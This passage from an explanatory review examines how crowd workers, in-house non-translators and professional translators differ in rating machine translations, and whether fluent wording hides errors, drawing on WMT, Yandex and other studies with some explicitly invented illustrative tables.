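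If we take the professionals' scores as correct, the crowd overrated machine translations by 1.3 points and these two human translations by 0.2. A larger crowd of the same kind would not remove such a bias. It had little effect on the German ranking of machines because the crowd overrated them all, but it would distort a test of human parity much more. The Chinese-to-English crowd's scores put a machine first, ahead of both human translations, while the MQM scores put both human translations significantly ahead of all eight machines.

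The critics of crowd rating had predicted both the higher scores for machines and the smaller gap between machines and people. Toral and colleagues had found a similarly reduced gap with five raters in 2018. The new evidence comes from hundreds of crowd workers, but it doesn't show why they rated as they did, because they differed from the professionals in translation training, rating experience, and how the researchers had recruited them.

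WMT's German raters, who weren't crowd workers, ranked Human-B first but placed two machine systems above Human-A. WMT's significance test put the three human translations in three separate groups, and Barrault and colleagues warned against treating a tie with one translator as a tie with human translators in general. A claim of parity can thus depend on which translator the machine is compared with, whoever does the rating.

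### A correct translation in unusual words

To make Human-P, the third human translation into German, linguists reworded Human-A as much as they could, using synonyms and different sentence structures. The method came from Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), who had linguists paraphrase existing references because ordinary references tend to stay close to the wording and structure of the source. Automatic metrics agreed better with human ratings when they used the paraphrases.

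Checking such a paraphrase takes more thought. In the medicine example, a rater who compares "Her physician told her to stay on the drug for the time being" with the German source will find no English word matching "nicht", even though the meaning is right.

The crowd ranked Human-P fifth, behind the Tohoku and Tencent systems. Both groups of professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine. Freitag and colleagues say this supports the idea that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easy to rate, while professionals can tell that a freer version is correct. They add that MQM protects free translations because annotators must identify an error before deducting points.

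The scores support this explanation less clearly than the ranks do. Human-P was a weaker translation than Human-A, with an MQM score of 1.41 instead of 0.91, so the rewording seems to have introduced some errors. The professionals' SQM score fell by 0.58 points from Human-A to Human-P and the crowd's by only 0.16, so the crowd was not especially hard on the paraphrase. It had scored the best machines so close to Human-A that even this small drop put Human-P behind two of them. A preference for literal wording could still partly explain why the machines scored so well, since machine translations tend to follow the source closely.

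Such a preference wouldn't be unique to crowds, either. WMT's researchers and translators, who could see the English source, gave Human-P its lowest rank, tenth of ten.

### What the professionals marked as wrong

The MQM annotations show how the human and machine translations differed. This table gives the average penalty points per segment. The human scores cover Human-A and Human-B but not the paraphrase.

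| Errors | German: human | German: machine | Ratio | English: human | English: machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.46 | 1.49 | 3.3 | 2.44 | 3.75 | 1.5 |
| Fluency | 0.15 | 0.32 | 2.1 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 1.1 |
| Other | 0.22 | 0.60 | 2.7 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.8 |
| All | 0.83 | 2.41 | 2.9 | 3.53 | 5.33 | 1.5 |

Accuracy accounts for about two thirds of the difference between human and machine translations in German and nearly three quarters in English. Fluency accounts for only about a tenth in German and 3% in English. Someone who judged the English translations only by how well they read would have little reason to prefer the human ones, much like the Chinese-to-English crowd. But that crowd gave a single score and marked no errors, so we can't tell which errors they missed and which they noticed but considered unimportant.

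The German system eTranslation offers a small test of whether the crowd mainly rewarded fluency. By the professionals' penalties, it was the best of the seven machines for fluency but only fourth for accuracy. If fluency had mattered most to the crowd, eTranslation should have come first among the machines, but the crowd ranked it fourth, one place lower than in the MQM ranking.

Most of the machines' accuracy penalties were for mistranslated words and phrases. The machines had 4.3 times as many penalty points for these as the human translators in German, and 1.9 times as many in English. German segments so garbled that annotators couldn't separate the errors were rare, but the machines had 28 times as many points for them as people did. In Chinese to English, the machines also had many penalty points for the format of names. They did better than people on omissions in that direction, and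 on additions in both. Human translators sometimes add words to make a text easier to follow, and Freitag and colleagues suggest that some of these additions may be right in context even though they match nothing in the source.

Fluency errors also counted for less because the annotators rarely rated them as major. In German, they rated 24% of accuracy errors as major but only 2% of fluency errors. In English, the figures were 69% and 11%. A ranking based on accuracy errors alone, or on major errors alone, is almost the same as the full MQM ranking, so the result doesn't depend much on the penalty for a minor error.

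The human translators into German were also more consistent. Their average score stayed near 1, the equivalent of one minor error per segment, in nearly every document. The machines came close to that score in some documents but did much worse in others. A reader who saw only the easier documents could reasonably have thought that the machines matched the human translators.

### How much the professionals differed, and how many ratings a ranking needs

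The professionals agreed on the order of the translations much more than on how bad they were. In German, the average penalty per segment ranged from 1.69 for the most lenient annotator to 2.45 for the strictest. In English, it ranged from 3.50 to 6.27, a wider gap than that between human and machine translations. If one annotator had scored only the human translations and another only the machine translations, the result could have depended more on the annotators than on the translations. To avoid this, each annotator scored all ten versions of a document.

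The annotators also used the categories differently. One German annotator marked relatively few accuracy errors but often labeled phrases awkward, while another hardly used that label. An MQM error profile from a single annotator would partly reflect that annotator's habits.

To compare agreement under the two methods, Freitag and colleagues sorted the MQM scores into seven bins to match SQM's seven levels. Average agreement between two annotators was 0.58 for German and 0.41 for English with MQM, but 0.30 and 0.17 with SQM. One pair of professionals scoring English with SQM had almost no agreement (0.008). Their group still produced almost the same ranking as MQM, because averaging thousands of scores removed most of the individual differences. Freitag and colleagues consider professional SQM good enough for a contest like WMT and recommend MQM for comparing systems that are very close.

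Professional ratings are expensive, so in the April 2021 version of the paper Freitag and colleagues estimated how many MQM ratings a reliable ranking requires. They simulated smaller evaluations from their data and compared each resulting ranking with the one from all their ratings. Reaching an average tau of 0.9 with the full ranking took 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. WMT had only about 670 and 1,720 ratings for each translation. Its raters used a different method, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that WMT would have had difficulty getting a stable ranking from professionals too.

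The estimates assume that annotators rate three consecutive segments from each document, with one rating per segment, and that they rate the same segments for every system. Three was a compromise between giving annotators some context and covering many texts. With a fixed budget of 900 ratings, the ranking became more accurate when the researchers spread the ratings over more documents. At three segments per document, 951 ratings would require 317 documents, but WMT's English test set had 130. Organisers following this advice would need to collect many more texts.

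### When automatic metrics did better than the raters

Freitag and colleagues also used MQM to test the automatic metrics from WMT's 2020 contest. On the machine translations alone, the metrics' average tau with MQM was 0.64 for English to German and 0.44 for Chinese to English, compared with 0.33 and 0.29 for WMT's human ratings of the same systems. Almost every metric's scores were closer to the professionals' ratings than the WMT raters' scores were, and the researchers concluded that the better metrics can outperform crowd workers.

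For English to German, however, WMT's raters were researchers and translators. The actual crowd, which used SQM, had a tau of 0.81 on those seven systems, well above the average metric. The average metric did better than both crowds only for Chinese to English. With so few systems, the metrics' correlations with MQM were on average statistically significant only for English to German.

The metrics were also poor at recognising good human translations. Including these lowered the average tau with MQM to 0.12 for German and 0.16 for English. Most metrics compare a translation with a reference, so a human translation that uses different words scores lower. Mathur and colleagues found that most metrics scored Human-P far below the machines when an ordinary human translation was the reference. With Human-P as the reference, all but one of the reference-based metrics placed both other human translations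 above every machine.

Mathur and colleagues also asked whether metrics could be used to find mistakes in human ratings. They selected translations for which all the metrics' scores conflicted with the judgments of WMT's raters. In German to English, for example, every metric scored Tohoku's system above OPPO's, while WMT's crowd ranked OPPO's higher. They then repeated part of the human evaluation using the same rating template, but with professional linguists instead of non-experts. Freitag and colleagues, one of whom also worked on that study, report that the rankings changed and came closer to the metrics' scores.

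Keeping the template the same was a good way to isolate the effect of the raters, but the selection of translations makes the result harder to interpret. Some of WMT's ratings must have been too high or too low by chance, and selecting translations whose ratings disagreed with every metric tends to pick those out. A second crowd would probably also have moved the scores towards the metrics, because it wouldn't have repeated the same chance errors. To measure how much the professionals contributed, the researchers would have needed a new group of non-experts to rate the same translations.

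## Is it translation training, or time and selection?

In the 2021 comparison, the professionals differed from the crowd in rating experience and recruitment as well as in translation training. Two newer comparisons, both of English-to-Russian translation, help separate these factors by adding a third group of raters. They have good English and aren't translators, but a company had tested and trained them, and they worked more slowly than WMT's annotators. They found far more errors than WMT's annotators and came fairly close to professional translators. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from something other than translation training.

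### Three groups rate the same Russian translations

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, by researchers at the Russian technology company Yandex and at Together AI, uses 497 segments of news, fiction, social media posts and transcribed speech from WMT's 2024 test set. Each segment has eight Russian translations, one by a human translator and seven by machines, most of them large language models, for a total of 3,976 translations to rate.

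Thirteen professional translators rated them. All had a degree in linguistics or translation and substantial industry experience. They had also passed an interview and a test in which they corrected translations, analysed the context and checked facts. They used a new method called RATE, in which the rater marks each error, gives it a category such as mistranslation, omission, grammar or fluency, and grades its severity from 1 (negligible or arguable) to 5 (critical). The rater then gives the segment two scores out of 100, one for accuracy and one for fluency.

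The second group was Yandex's in-house evaluators, native Russian speakers who had tested at an advanced level of English (C1). Yandex didn't require a translation degree or translation experience. These evaluators used Error Span Annotation (ESA). WMT's annotators had also used ESA in the 2024 campaign, and their ratings formed the third set.

| | WMT's annotators | In-house non-translators | Professional translators |
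|---|---|---|---|
| Method | ESA | ESA | RATE |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Minor errors | 0.43 | 1.66 | 2.59 |
| Median time per translated segment | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Groups of systems told apart, by score | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Groups of systems told apart, by error penalties | 4 | 5 | 8 |

For the professional translators, errors with a severity of 4 or 5 count as major and those with a severity of 2 or 3 as minor. The few remaining errors had a severity of 1.

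The in-house non-translators marked five times as many errors as WMT's annotators. That increase is two thirds of the difference between WMT's annotators and the translators. The non-translators marked almost as many major errors as the translators, and the extra errors the translators marked were mainly minor.

The two groups marked similar numbers of errors, but often different ones. The translators marked 65% of the errors that the non-translators found, and the non-translators marked 52% of the errors that the translators found. When two non-translators rated the same translation, the errors they marked overlapped by only 59%, so a translator and a non-translator disagreed about as much as two non-translators did.

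WMT's annotators were usually right when they marked an error, since the translators also marked 90% of the errors they did. But the annotators found only 21% of the errors that the translators found.

### Who WMT's annotators were

The researchers conclude that the choice of annotators may matter more than the rating method, but they don't describe the people who rated for WMT. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) write in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that professional translators did the rating for every language pair. But their table of annotator profiles lists a "paid expert crowd" from Toloka for English to Russian, like the one Toloka supplied in 2025. The seven raters may have included translators, but Toloka had chosen them for their record as crowd workers.

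The 34 seconds in the table comes from the English-to-German trial of ESA. In the 2024 campaign, WMT's annotators averaged 23 seconds per segment for English to Russian, so the professional translators spent about 16 times as long, rather than the 11 times that 34 seconds would give.

WMT checked its annotators' work with deliberately damaged translations. In the final data for all languages, annotators scored 96% of these lower than the originals. People can evidently pass such a test even if they read quickly and overlook most ordinary errors.

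Both groups used ESA, but the in-house evaluators saw all eight translations of a segment together and had extra examples of major and minor errors in Russian. Seeing the translations together is unlikely to explain a fivefold increase by itself. When Zouhar and colleagues showed professional translators one Japanese translation at a time, the translators marked an average of 1.9 errors per segment, compared with 1.3, 1.5 and 1.6 when they saw two, three and four at once.

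### Clearer differences in much the same order

WMT's scores separated only one of the eight translations from the rest, leaving the other seven tied. This may be partly because the sample was smaller: the 2024 campaign collected 370 ratings per system for English to Russian, compared with 497 from each of the other rater groups. The researchers also describe the machines as the seven top-rated systems, but one of them, Llama3-70B, had come 13th of 14 in WMT's official ranking, so telling it apart from the others took little skill.

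These are the average scores, with ranks in brackets. The translators' overall score is the average of their accuracy and fluency scores.

| Translation | WMT's annotators | In-house non-translators | Translators, overall | Translators, accuracy | Translators, fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 89.1 (3) | 73.0 (3) | 83.9 (1) | 80.8 (3) | 87.1 (1) |
| Dubformer | 90.5 (1) | 76.0 (1) | 83.9 (2) | 83.7 (1) | 84.1 (2) |
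| Claude 3.5 | 88.5 (4) | 75.5 (2) | 80.6 (3) | 82.4 (2) | 78.8 (5) |
| Unbabel | 89.4 (2) | 70.6 (5) | 78.6 (4) | 76.1 (5) | 81.1 (4) |
| Yandex | 86.8 (5) | 70.6 (4) | 78.3 (5) | 73.9 (6) | 82.8 (3) |
| GPT-4 | 85.7 (6) | 70.0 (6) | 76.5 (6) | 78.1 (4) | 74.8 (7) |
| Online-G | 85.6 (7) | 68.0 (7) | 74.4 (7) | 71.5 (7) | 77.3 (6) |
| Llama3-70B | 78.2 (8) | 63.2 (8) | 70.2 (8) | 71.4 (8) | 69.0 (8) |

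Eight translations form 28 pairs. WMT's annotators and the in-house non-translators each put 25 of them in the same order as the translators' overall scores, a Kendall's tau of 0.79 for both groups, even though WMT's annotators had marked only a seventh as many errors as the translators. The in-house group's extra care made more of the differences statistically significant but hardly changed the order.

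Unlike the crowds of 2021, the in-house non-translators show no sign of favouring machines. Both groups without required translation experience scored at least one machine above the human translation, while the translators narrowly put the human translation first. But these scores aren't directly comparable, because ESA's scale mainly measures how much of the meaning a translation preserves, whereas fluency makes up half of the translators' overall score. For accuracy alone, the translators had the same top three as the in-house non-translators, in the same order, and put the human translation 2.8 points behind Dubformer, compared with 3.0 for the non-translators.

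The two best systems thus beat the human translator on accuracy, but every system trailed them on fluency. In the older evaluations, the human translators' lead came mostly from accuracy. However, the new result depends on a single human translation, and Kocmi, Avramidis and their co-authors had doubts about that translation. An automatic check for errors gave the Russian and Hindi references the lowest scores of all the languages, and the agency that supplied the Russian reference improved it after seeing the result. A better human translation might have come first on accuracy too.

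### How many severe errors each group finds

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Yandex, made the groups easier to compare. The researchers needed human baselines for testing automatic evaluators, including their own, ORBIT. They chose 300 difficult English segments from WMT's 2024 and 2025 test sets, each with two Russian translations that differed in quality.

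Their pool had 35 professional translators and 82 in-house non-translators, and this time both groups used RATE and received the same training materials. The translators had passed a selection test like the one in the earlier study, but a degree was now preferred, not required. The non-translators rated the translations both one at a time and side by side, while the translators rated them only side by side.

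Three translators rated each translation. The researchers used two of them as the standard and compared everyone else, including the third translator, with each of the two. Recall is the share of the standard's errors that a rater also marked. Precision is the share of the rater's marks that match an error in the standard. Severe errors are those rated 4 or 5 in the standard.

| Raters | Recall, all errors | Recall, severe errors | Precision, all errors | Chose the better translation |
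|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's annotators | 12.3% | 26.6% | 61.9% | 42.7% |
| Non-translators, one at a time | 31.8% | 49.8% | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| Non-translators, side by side | 39.3% | 55.7% | 47.1% | 68.0% |
| Translators, side by side | 46.8% | 65.3% | 44.3% | 75.3% |

WMT's annotators found 38.7 percentage points fewer severe errors than the translators. In-house non-translators who saw one translation at a time found 23.2 points more than WMT's annotators, and seeing two at a time added another 5.9. That leaves only 9.6 points, a quarter of the gap, to be explained by translation training and everything else that set the translators apart.

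The non-translators overlooked more errors than the translators, but their precision was slightly higher, so they weren't objecting to good phrases out of ignorance. WMT's annotators had the highest precision, probably because they marked only the most obvious errors.

The last column makes WMT's annotators look worse than someone tossing a coin, who would choose the better translation half the time. The likely reason is ties. The researchers calculated each translation's score from the marked errors, so if an annotator marked nothing in either translation, both got the same score and neither counted as better. Popov and colleagues don't state how they counted such cases. If they counted ties as wrong answers, and a third of the pairs were tied, WMT's annotators were right about

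42.7 / 66.7 ≈ 64%

of the pairs that they did put in order, which is close to the non-translators' 65.0%.

A third is only an assumption, but ties must be common among people who mark so few errors. In the trial of ESA, Kocmi and colleagues note that WMT's specialists in German found no errors in 30.8% of segments, even though they marked far more errors than the trial's annotators. ESA also ranks translations by the annotator's score out of 100, which can separate two translations with no marked errors. The 42.7% figure excludes this score, so it probably understates how well WMT's annotators can choose between translations.

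### Volunteers and a professional in Basque

The Russian studies compared people who were all paid. In *Analysis of the Annotations from a Crowd MT Evaluation Initiative*, Aranberri (2024) compared 44 volunteers with herself, a professional translator. The volunteers answered appeals on social media and on university and translators' mailing lists, so some of them may have been translators. They scored Spanish-to-Basque translations of single sentences from 0 to 100, giving 1,186 ratings in all. Aranberri scored the same translations without seeing the volunteers' scores or knowing which translations came from machines.

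| Translation | Volunteers | Professional translator |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 77.8 | 78.1 |
| System 2 | 78.5 | 79.9 |
| System 3 | 61.2 | 58.7 |
| Human reference | 66.0 | 84.1 |
| Deliberately damaged | 18.2 | 10.0 |

The volunteers ranked the three systems as well as the professional did. Scores for single translations also agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.768, where 1 would mean identical scores. But the volunteers ranked the human translations below two of the systems, while Aranberri ranked them above all three.

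Carelessness doesn't explain the volunteers' ratings. Even those who agreed best with Aranberri rated the machine translations higher on average than the human ones, at 74.0 to 71.0. Aranberri gave the same machine translations an average of 73.0 and the human ones 83.1. The volunteers were also unpaid, so they had no financial reason to hurry, although nobody recorded how long they took.

Lack of context may have played a part. The human translations came partly from subtitles, talks and literature, where a free translation can look wrong outside its original text. Aranberri noticed that she too favoured close translations when she saw only one sentence. The study had one professional and 86 volunteer ratings of human translations, so it can't show whether other translators would have been as generous as she was.

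Training may also change how severely people judge obvious errors. Each damaged translation contained a run of Spanish words in the middle of a Basque sentence, which no bilingual reader could miss. Yet eight volunteers gave at least one of these translations a score of 50 or more, while Aranberri never gave one more than 38. She thinks the volunteers gave credit for the parts that were right, whereas a translator would consider the whole sentence unusable.

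### What else differed between the groups

In *Beyond Prompts*, the translators spent a median of 14 minutes on each segment and the non-translators 5, while WMT's 2025 annotators spent about 68 seconds. Popov and colleagues say the translators earned roughly twice as much per hour as the non-translators, though the paper's cost estimates imply about $14 an hour compared with $4. Better-paid people who spend nearly three times as long on a segment might find another tenth of the severe errors whether or not they are translators.

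Raters may also take longer because they find more errors. In RATE, they categorise each error, grade it and write a comment, so those who see more errors need more time to record them. The in-house group in the earlier study had less to fill in because ESA has no error categories.

Comparisons among professionals suggest that effort matters a lot. Zouhar and colleagues had two groups of professional translators use the same method, with one translation on the screen. One group spent 167 seconds and marked 3.5 errors per segment, while the other spent 78 seconds and marked 1.9. The groups rated different selections of systems, which could explain some of the difference. In the trial of ESA, bilingual speakers marked 0.45 errors per segment and translators marked 1.00. But professionals with MQM experience marked hardly more than the bilingual speakers, and far fewer than WMT's specialists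 had marked in the same German texts. Being a professional evidently doesn't ensure thorough marking.

The standard also favours the translators. A third translator who has passed the same test and learned the same conventions is likely to agree with the other two about what counts as an error, even where a reasonable reader might not. Some of the 9.6 points may come from these shared conventions. If non-translators had set the standard, the translators would probably have had lower recall than the non-translators.

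Both studies compare translators with non-translators only on English-to-Russian translation, and Yandex's system was among those rated. Four of the first study's six researchers had worked on Yandex's entry to WMT in 2024. The ratings don't seem to have favored it much, since the professional translators ranked it fifth, as WMT's annotators had. But Yandex selected, trained and paid both new groups of raters, so another company's non-translators might not do as well.

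### An experiment that would separate the causes

The first study acknowledges that it should ideally have used the same annotators for every method, but could not afford to. To separate the effect of training from that of time, an experiment would also need translators who work quickly and non-translators who work slowly.

Researchers could recruit professional translators and bilingual non-translators with equal scores in a language test, pay everyone the same hourly wage, and give them the same instructions and display. Each person would rate some documents with a limit of one minute per segment and others with a limit of five, in random order. Zouhar and colleagues used this kind of design to compare displays, and made sure nobody saw the same document under two conditions. Since each person rates under both time limits, differences in personal strictness largely cancel out. Translation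 training can't vary within a person in this way, so the experiment would need dozens of people in each group.

Some people would finish early whatever the time limit, so the researchers could also ask for a second pass. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), for example, professional translators reviewed error annotations that they or others had made.

To measure the effect of selection, a study would give everyone the test in correcting translations and keep those who failed. If non-translators who passed found as many errors as translators who passed, organisers could rely on the test and ignore degrees.

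The standard shouldn't depend on either group's opinion. The researchers could plant fluent errors whose location they know. These invented figures show what share of the planted errors each group might find:

| Possible cause of the gap | Non-translators, 1 minute | Non-translators, 5 minutes | Translators, 1 minute | Translators, 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 30% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
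| Training alone | 30% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Time and training, independently | 30% | 45% | 45% | 60% |
| Training, but only with enough time | 30% | 30% | 30% | 60% |

All four explanations make the same predictions about hurried non-translators and unhurried translators, so comparing only those two groups can't distinguish between them. Yandex's non-translators, who took a median of five minutes, roughly correspond to the second column. They found about half of the severe errors, while WMT's annotators found 26.6%, so training alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Neither Yandex study included translators who had only a minute. If such translators did no better than hurried non-translators, WMT could gain more by paying its current annotators to work slowly than by replacing them with translators who have to rush.

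## Is fluency what misleads raters?

Raters who aren't translators miss many errors. In the newer of the two Yandex studies, WMT's annotators marked only about a quarter of the severe ones. Critics of crowd rating usually say that people don't notice the errors because the text around them reads so well. That is harder to establish than the fact that they miss errors, since they might also miss them in clumsy text because they hurry or don't know the source language well enough. To show that fluency is the cause, researchers would have to compare how raters react to the same mistake in a smooth sentence and in a clumsy one.

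### Two ways fluency could mislead

A rater may see a mistake but care more about how the sentence reads, or may not see the mistake at all. The effect of a rater's priorities is easy to model as a weighted sum, in which the two weights add up to 1:

score = (adequacy weight × adequacy) + (fluency weight × fluency)

These invented figures show what happens when two raters with opposite priorities score four systems:

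| System | Adequacy | Fluency | Score with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | Score with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system A | 40 | 35 | 39 | 36 |
| Old system B | 60 | 55 | 59 | 56 |
| Strong system C | 90 | 92 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| Strong system D | 80 | 95 | 83 | 92 |

B keeps more of the meaning than A and also reads better, so every rater puts it first, however they weigh meaning against fluency. C keeps more of the meaning than D but reads slightly less well, so their order depends on how the rater weighs the two. This could explain why crowd workers matched experts on the old statistical systems but disagreed with professionals about neural ones.

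However, a rater would put D first only if they gave fluency more than 10/13, or 77%, of the weight, which would be odd for someone whose task is to judge meaning. The required weight falls as the systems get closer in adequacy. If C led by only 3 points for adequacy, the same as D's lead for fluency, anyone who gave fluency more than half the weight would prefer D.

In the 2021 comparison, professionals' error counts favoured the human translations into English for accuracy and, very slightly, for fluency, yet the crowd gave its top score to a machine. However raters weigh accuracy against fluency, a translation that is better on both should score higher. Different priorities are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the crowd may have overlooked errors.

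An experiment could tell these possibilities apart with four versions of the medicine sentence. Two would be smooth and two clumsy, and one of each pair would leave out "not". Each rater would score only one version, and the researchers would compare the averages. The figures here are again invented:

| What raters do | Points lost for the missing "not", smooth sentence | Points lost for the missing "not", clumsy sentence | Points lost for clumsiness alone |
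|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the error and care most about meaning | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Notice the error but care most about fluency | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Overlook the error when the sentence is smooth | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Overlook all kinds of problems because they hurry | 10 | 10 | 3 |

If smooth wording hides errors, raters should deduct far fewer points for a missing "not" in a smooth sentence than in a clumsy one. No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 varies fluency this way while keeping the meaning error the same, so the available evidence is less direct.

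### Whether accuracy and fluency rise together

In WMT's 2016 trial of Direct Assessment, crowd workers rated adequacy and fluency in separate tasks, so we can check whether real systems behaved like the invented ones. For each of the six languages translated into English, systems with higher average adequacy scores also tended to have higher average fluency scores. The correlations, calculated from the published averages, range from 0.72 for Romanian to 0.98 for Czech and Turkish.

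Very bad systems account for some of the correlation between fluency and adequacy. For Russian to English, the correlation across ten systems is 0.83, but it falls to 0.30 without the weakest one, so fluency is a poor guide to adequacy among the other nine.

The Romanian-to-English contest had a real pair like systems C and D. Online-B scored 73.9 for adequacy and 66.7 for fluency, while the University of Edinburgh's neural system scored 71.2 and 71.9. Online-B comes out ahead in a weighted sum only if adequacy gets more than about two thirds of the weight. WMT's researchers, who ranked the systems on overall quality, could not rank one above the other. The crowd workers who rated adequacy put Online-B first, even though Edinburgh's English was more fluent.

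*Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) found a similar split in WMT's more recent MQM annotations. Across all the translations, accuracy and fluency scores correlated at 0.39. But among different translations of the same source segment, the correlation was usually negative, so the more accurate versions tended to be less fluent. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds in a whole data set disappears or reverses within its parts. It can arise here because translations of easy sentences tend to score well on both measures and translations of hard sentences badly on both.

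One example is "I issued you a refund of the book", translated into German. A version that used the everyday verb for "gave" scored 23 out of 25 for accuracy and 25 for fluency. A version that used the exact verb for "issued", in a tense normally found in formal writing, scored 25 for accuracy and 23 for fluency. Some of this trade-off may come from the annotation method, since an annotator who marks a doubtful phrase as an accuracy error doesn't usually mark it as a fluency error too.

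WMT compares systems on the same source segments, and the trade-off between accuracy and fluency appears at that level. With a single overall score, each rater decides how to balance the two. Lim and colleagues suggest collecting separate scores for accuracy and fluency, as WMT did in 2016. This would let the organisers choose the weights, but it wouldn't help with errors that raters overlook.

### How often a fluent translation is badly wrong

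Neural systems can produce a fluent sentence that has nothing to do with the source, an error that statistical systems rarely made. *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation* (Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues, 2019) estimated how often this happened in 36 systems, half statistical and half neural, that translated TED talks into English from six languages.

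They classified the translations automatically. A translation counted as fluent if its word sequences were about as predictable as those in ordinary human translations. It counted as inadequate if it shared too few words and too little meaning with the reference. They set that limit so that 99% of pairs of unrelated sentences would fall below it. One neural system, for example, produced a fluent but inadequate translation when it turned a Chinese sentence about crows teaching their young into "i'm afraid i'm not going to have to go to bed."

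In every system, fewer than 2% of segments were fluent but inadequate. The share was consistently higher for neural systems than for statistical ones, and highest for neural systems trained on other kinds of text and then used to translate talks from Chinese or Korean. Further training on talks reduced the problem. These systems are long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current ones fail in this way.

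The method also detects only gross failures. If a translation of the medicine sentence omitted "not", it would still share nearly all its words with the reference and so count as adequate. The 2% therefore does not estimate how many fluent sentences contain a serious error.

Failures this rare can't explain why crowds score machines so generously. Even if raters gave every such translation 90 out of 100 when it deserved 0, a rate of 2% would raise the system's average by only 1.8 points. In the 2021 comparison, the English-to-German crowd scored the machines 1.3 points higher than the professionals did on a scale of 0 to 6, or about 22 points on a scale of 0 to 100. If fluent errors account for a difference that large, they must be mainly smaller and more common ones, such as a wrong word in an otherwise good sentence.

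### What readers notice

Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, compared how clumsy translations and misleading ones affect people's trust. Their 89 participants, all adults in the United States, read five machine translations of news passages. After each, they rated their trust in the translation and in the system, then saw a human translation of the same passage and said whether their trust had changed. Everyone saw the same texts except the fourth, which was a good translation for 29 people, a clumsy one for 32, and a smooth one with the wrong meaning for 28.

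Average trust in the system fell significantly, from 3.50 to 2.31, after people saw the clumsy translation, but it recovered as soon as they saw another good one. After the misleading translation, trust fell by only 0.21, not significantly different from the change among people who had seen a good translation.

Even seeing a human translation didn't lower people's trust in the misleading machine translation. Their average trust was 3.00 before they saw the human version and 3.11 afterwards, although they had just answered a question about the passage's meaning in line with the machine's mistake. This may be a problem for reference-based rating, in which raters are expected to spot fluent errors by comparing the machine's output with a correct translation. But Martindale and Carpuat didn't check whether participants had understood the human version, and some may never have realised that the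 machine translation had misled them.

The study was a pilot with one example of each kind of error. The clumsy translation was so hard to follow that half of the otherwise successful readers got its comprehension question wrong. People may have lost trust in it because they couldn't understand it, not just because it read badly.

Professional translators also rely on fluency when they can't see the source. In *Machine Translation Believability* (Martindale, Duh and Carpuat, 2021), 63 salaried translators rated neural translations from Arabic, Farsi and Korean. They first read only the English and scored its fluency and how likely its meaning was to match the original. Then they saw the source and scored adequacy. They took about two minutes per segment and had no reason to rush, since they weren't paid by the item.

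Believability correlated at 0.94 with fluency but only at 0.73 with adequacy. About 22% of the translations with below-average adequacy were more believable than average. But good grammar alone didn't convince the translators, who rated "we need a human body. we should eat it." as fluent but not believable. Because the study used their adequacy scores as its standard, it can't show how many fluent errors they missed when they could see the source.

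In the closest recent experiment, reported in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington four short Spanish messages with their English translations. The visitors said whether each translation seemed correct, unclear or problematic, and chose which of two pictures matched the message. The first and last translations were correct, and the middle two each contained either a fluency error or an error in meaning, depending on the group.

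| Visitors' own estimate of their Spanish | Number | Noticed fluency errors | Noticed errors in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | yes | yes |
| Some | 353 | yes | no |
| None | 63 | no | no |

"Noticed" here means that the group rated the faulty translations significantly lower than the correct ones. As critics of crowd rating would predict, visitors with some Spanish objected to awkward English but accepted wrong meanings. They and the visitors without Spanish also chose the wrong picture more often when the mistranslation pointed to it. Visitors with good Spanish chose the right picture about equally often whatever the error, though they had not been selected for training in translation.

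The results for visitors without Spanish are hard to explain if fluency is the main cause. These visitors didn't notice even the fluency errors, which English speakers in an earlier check could spot from the English alone. Smooth wording can't have hidden these errors, because the errors themselves made the wording awkward. Perhaps the visitors blamed the odd phrasing on the Spanish, or perhaps 63 people were too few to produce a clear result.

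Xiao and colleagues also used different sentences for fluency errors and misleading errors, and the two types overlap. In one fluency error, a stringed instrument became a "bristle instrument", which is arguably wrong in meaning too. In one misleading error, the Spanish for "I stepped on" became "Write". Comparing such sentences can't show whether either mistake would have been easier to notice in clumsier or smoother English.

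Studies of other machine-written text also found that non-experts pay close attention to form. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) asked crowd workers whether a person or a language model had written a story, news article or recipe. The workers were right 57.9% of the time for GPT-2, but only 49.9% for its more fluent successor GPT-3, no better than guessing. When they explained their answers, they commented on form nearly twice as often as on content. Brief training raised their accuracy on GPT-3 to 55% at most.

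*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared crowd workers with English teachers. According to a summary in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), the workers couldn't tell GPT-2's stories from human ones, while the teachers clearly preferred the human ones. Later research reviewed in *Language Model Behavior* (2023) found that people tend to take more grammatical text for human writing, although human writing is less grammatical. Answers in newer crowd studies may not show what people notice, because some workers use language models to do their tasks. *Art or Artifice?* (2023) cites an estimate that 33 to 46% of crowd workers did so.

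These experiments support the idea that untrained readers judge text by its surface features. But guessing who wrote a story differs from checking a translation, where the rater has a source or reference to compare it with.

### Literal wording, references and haste

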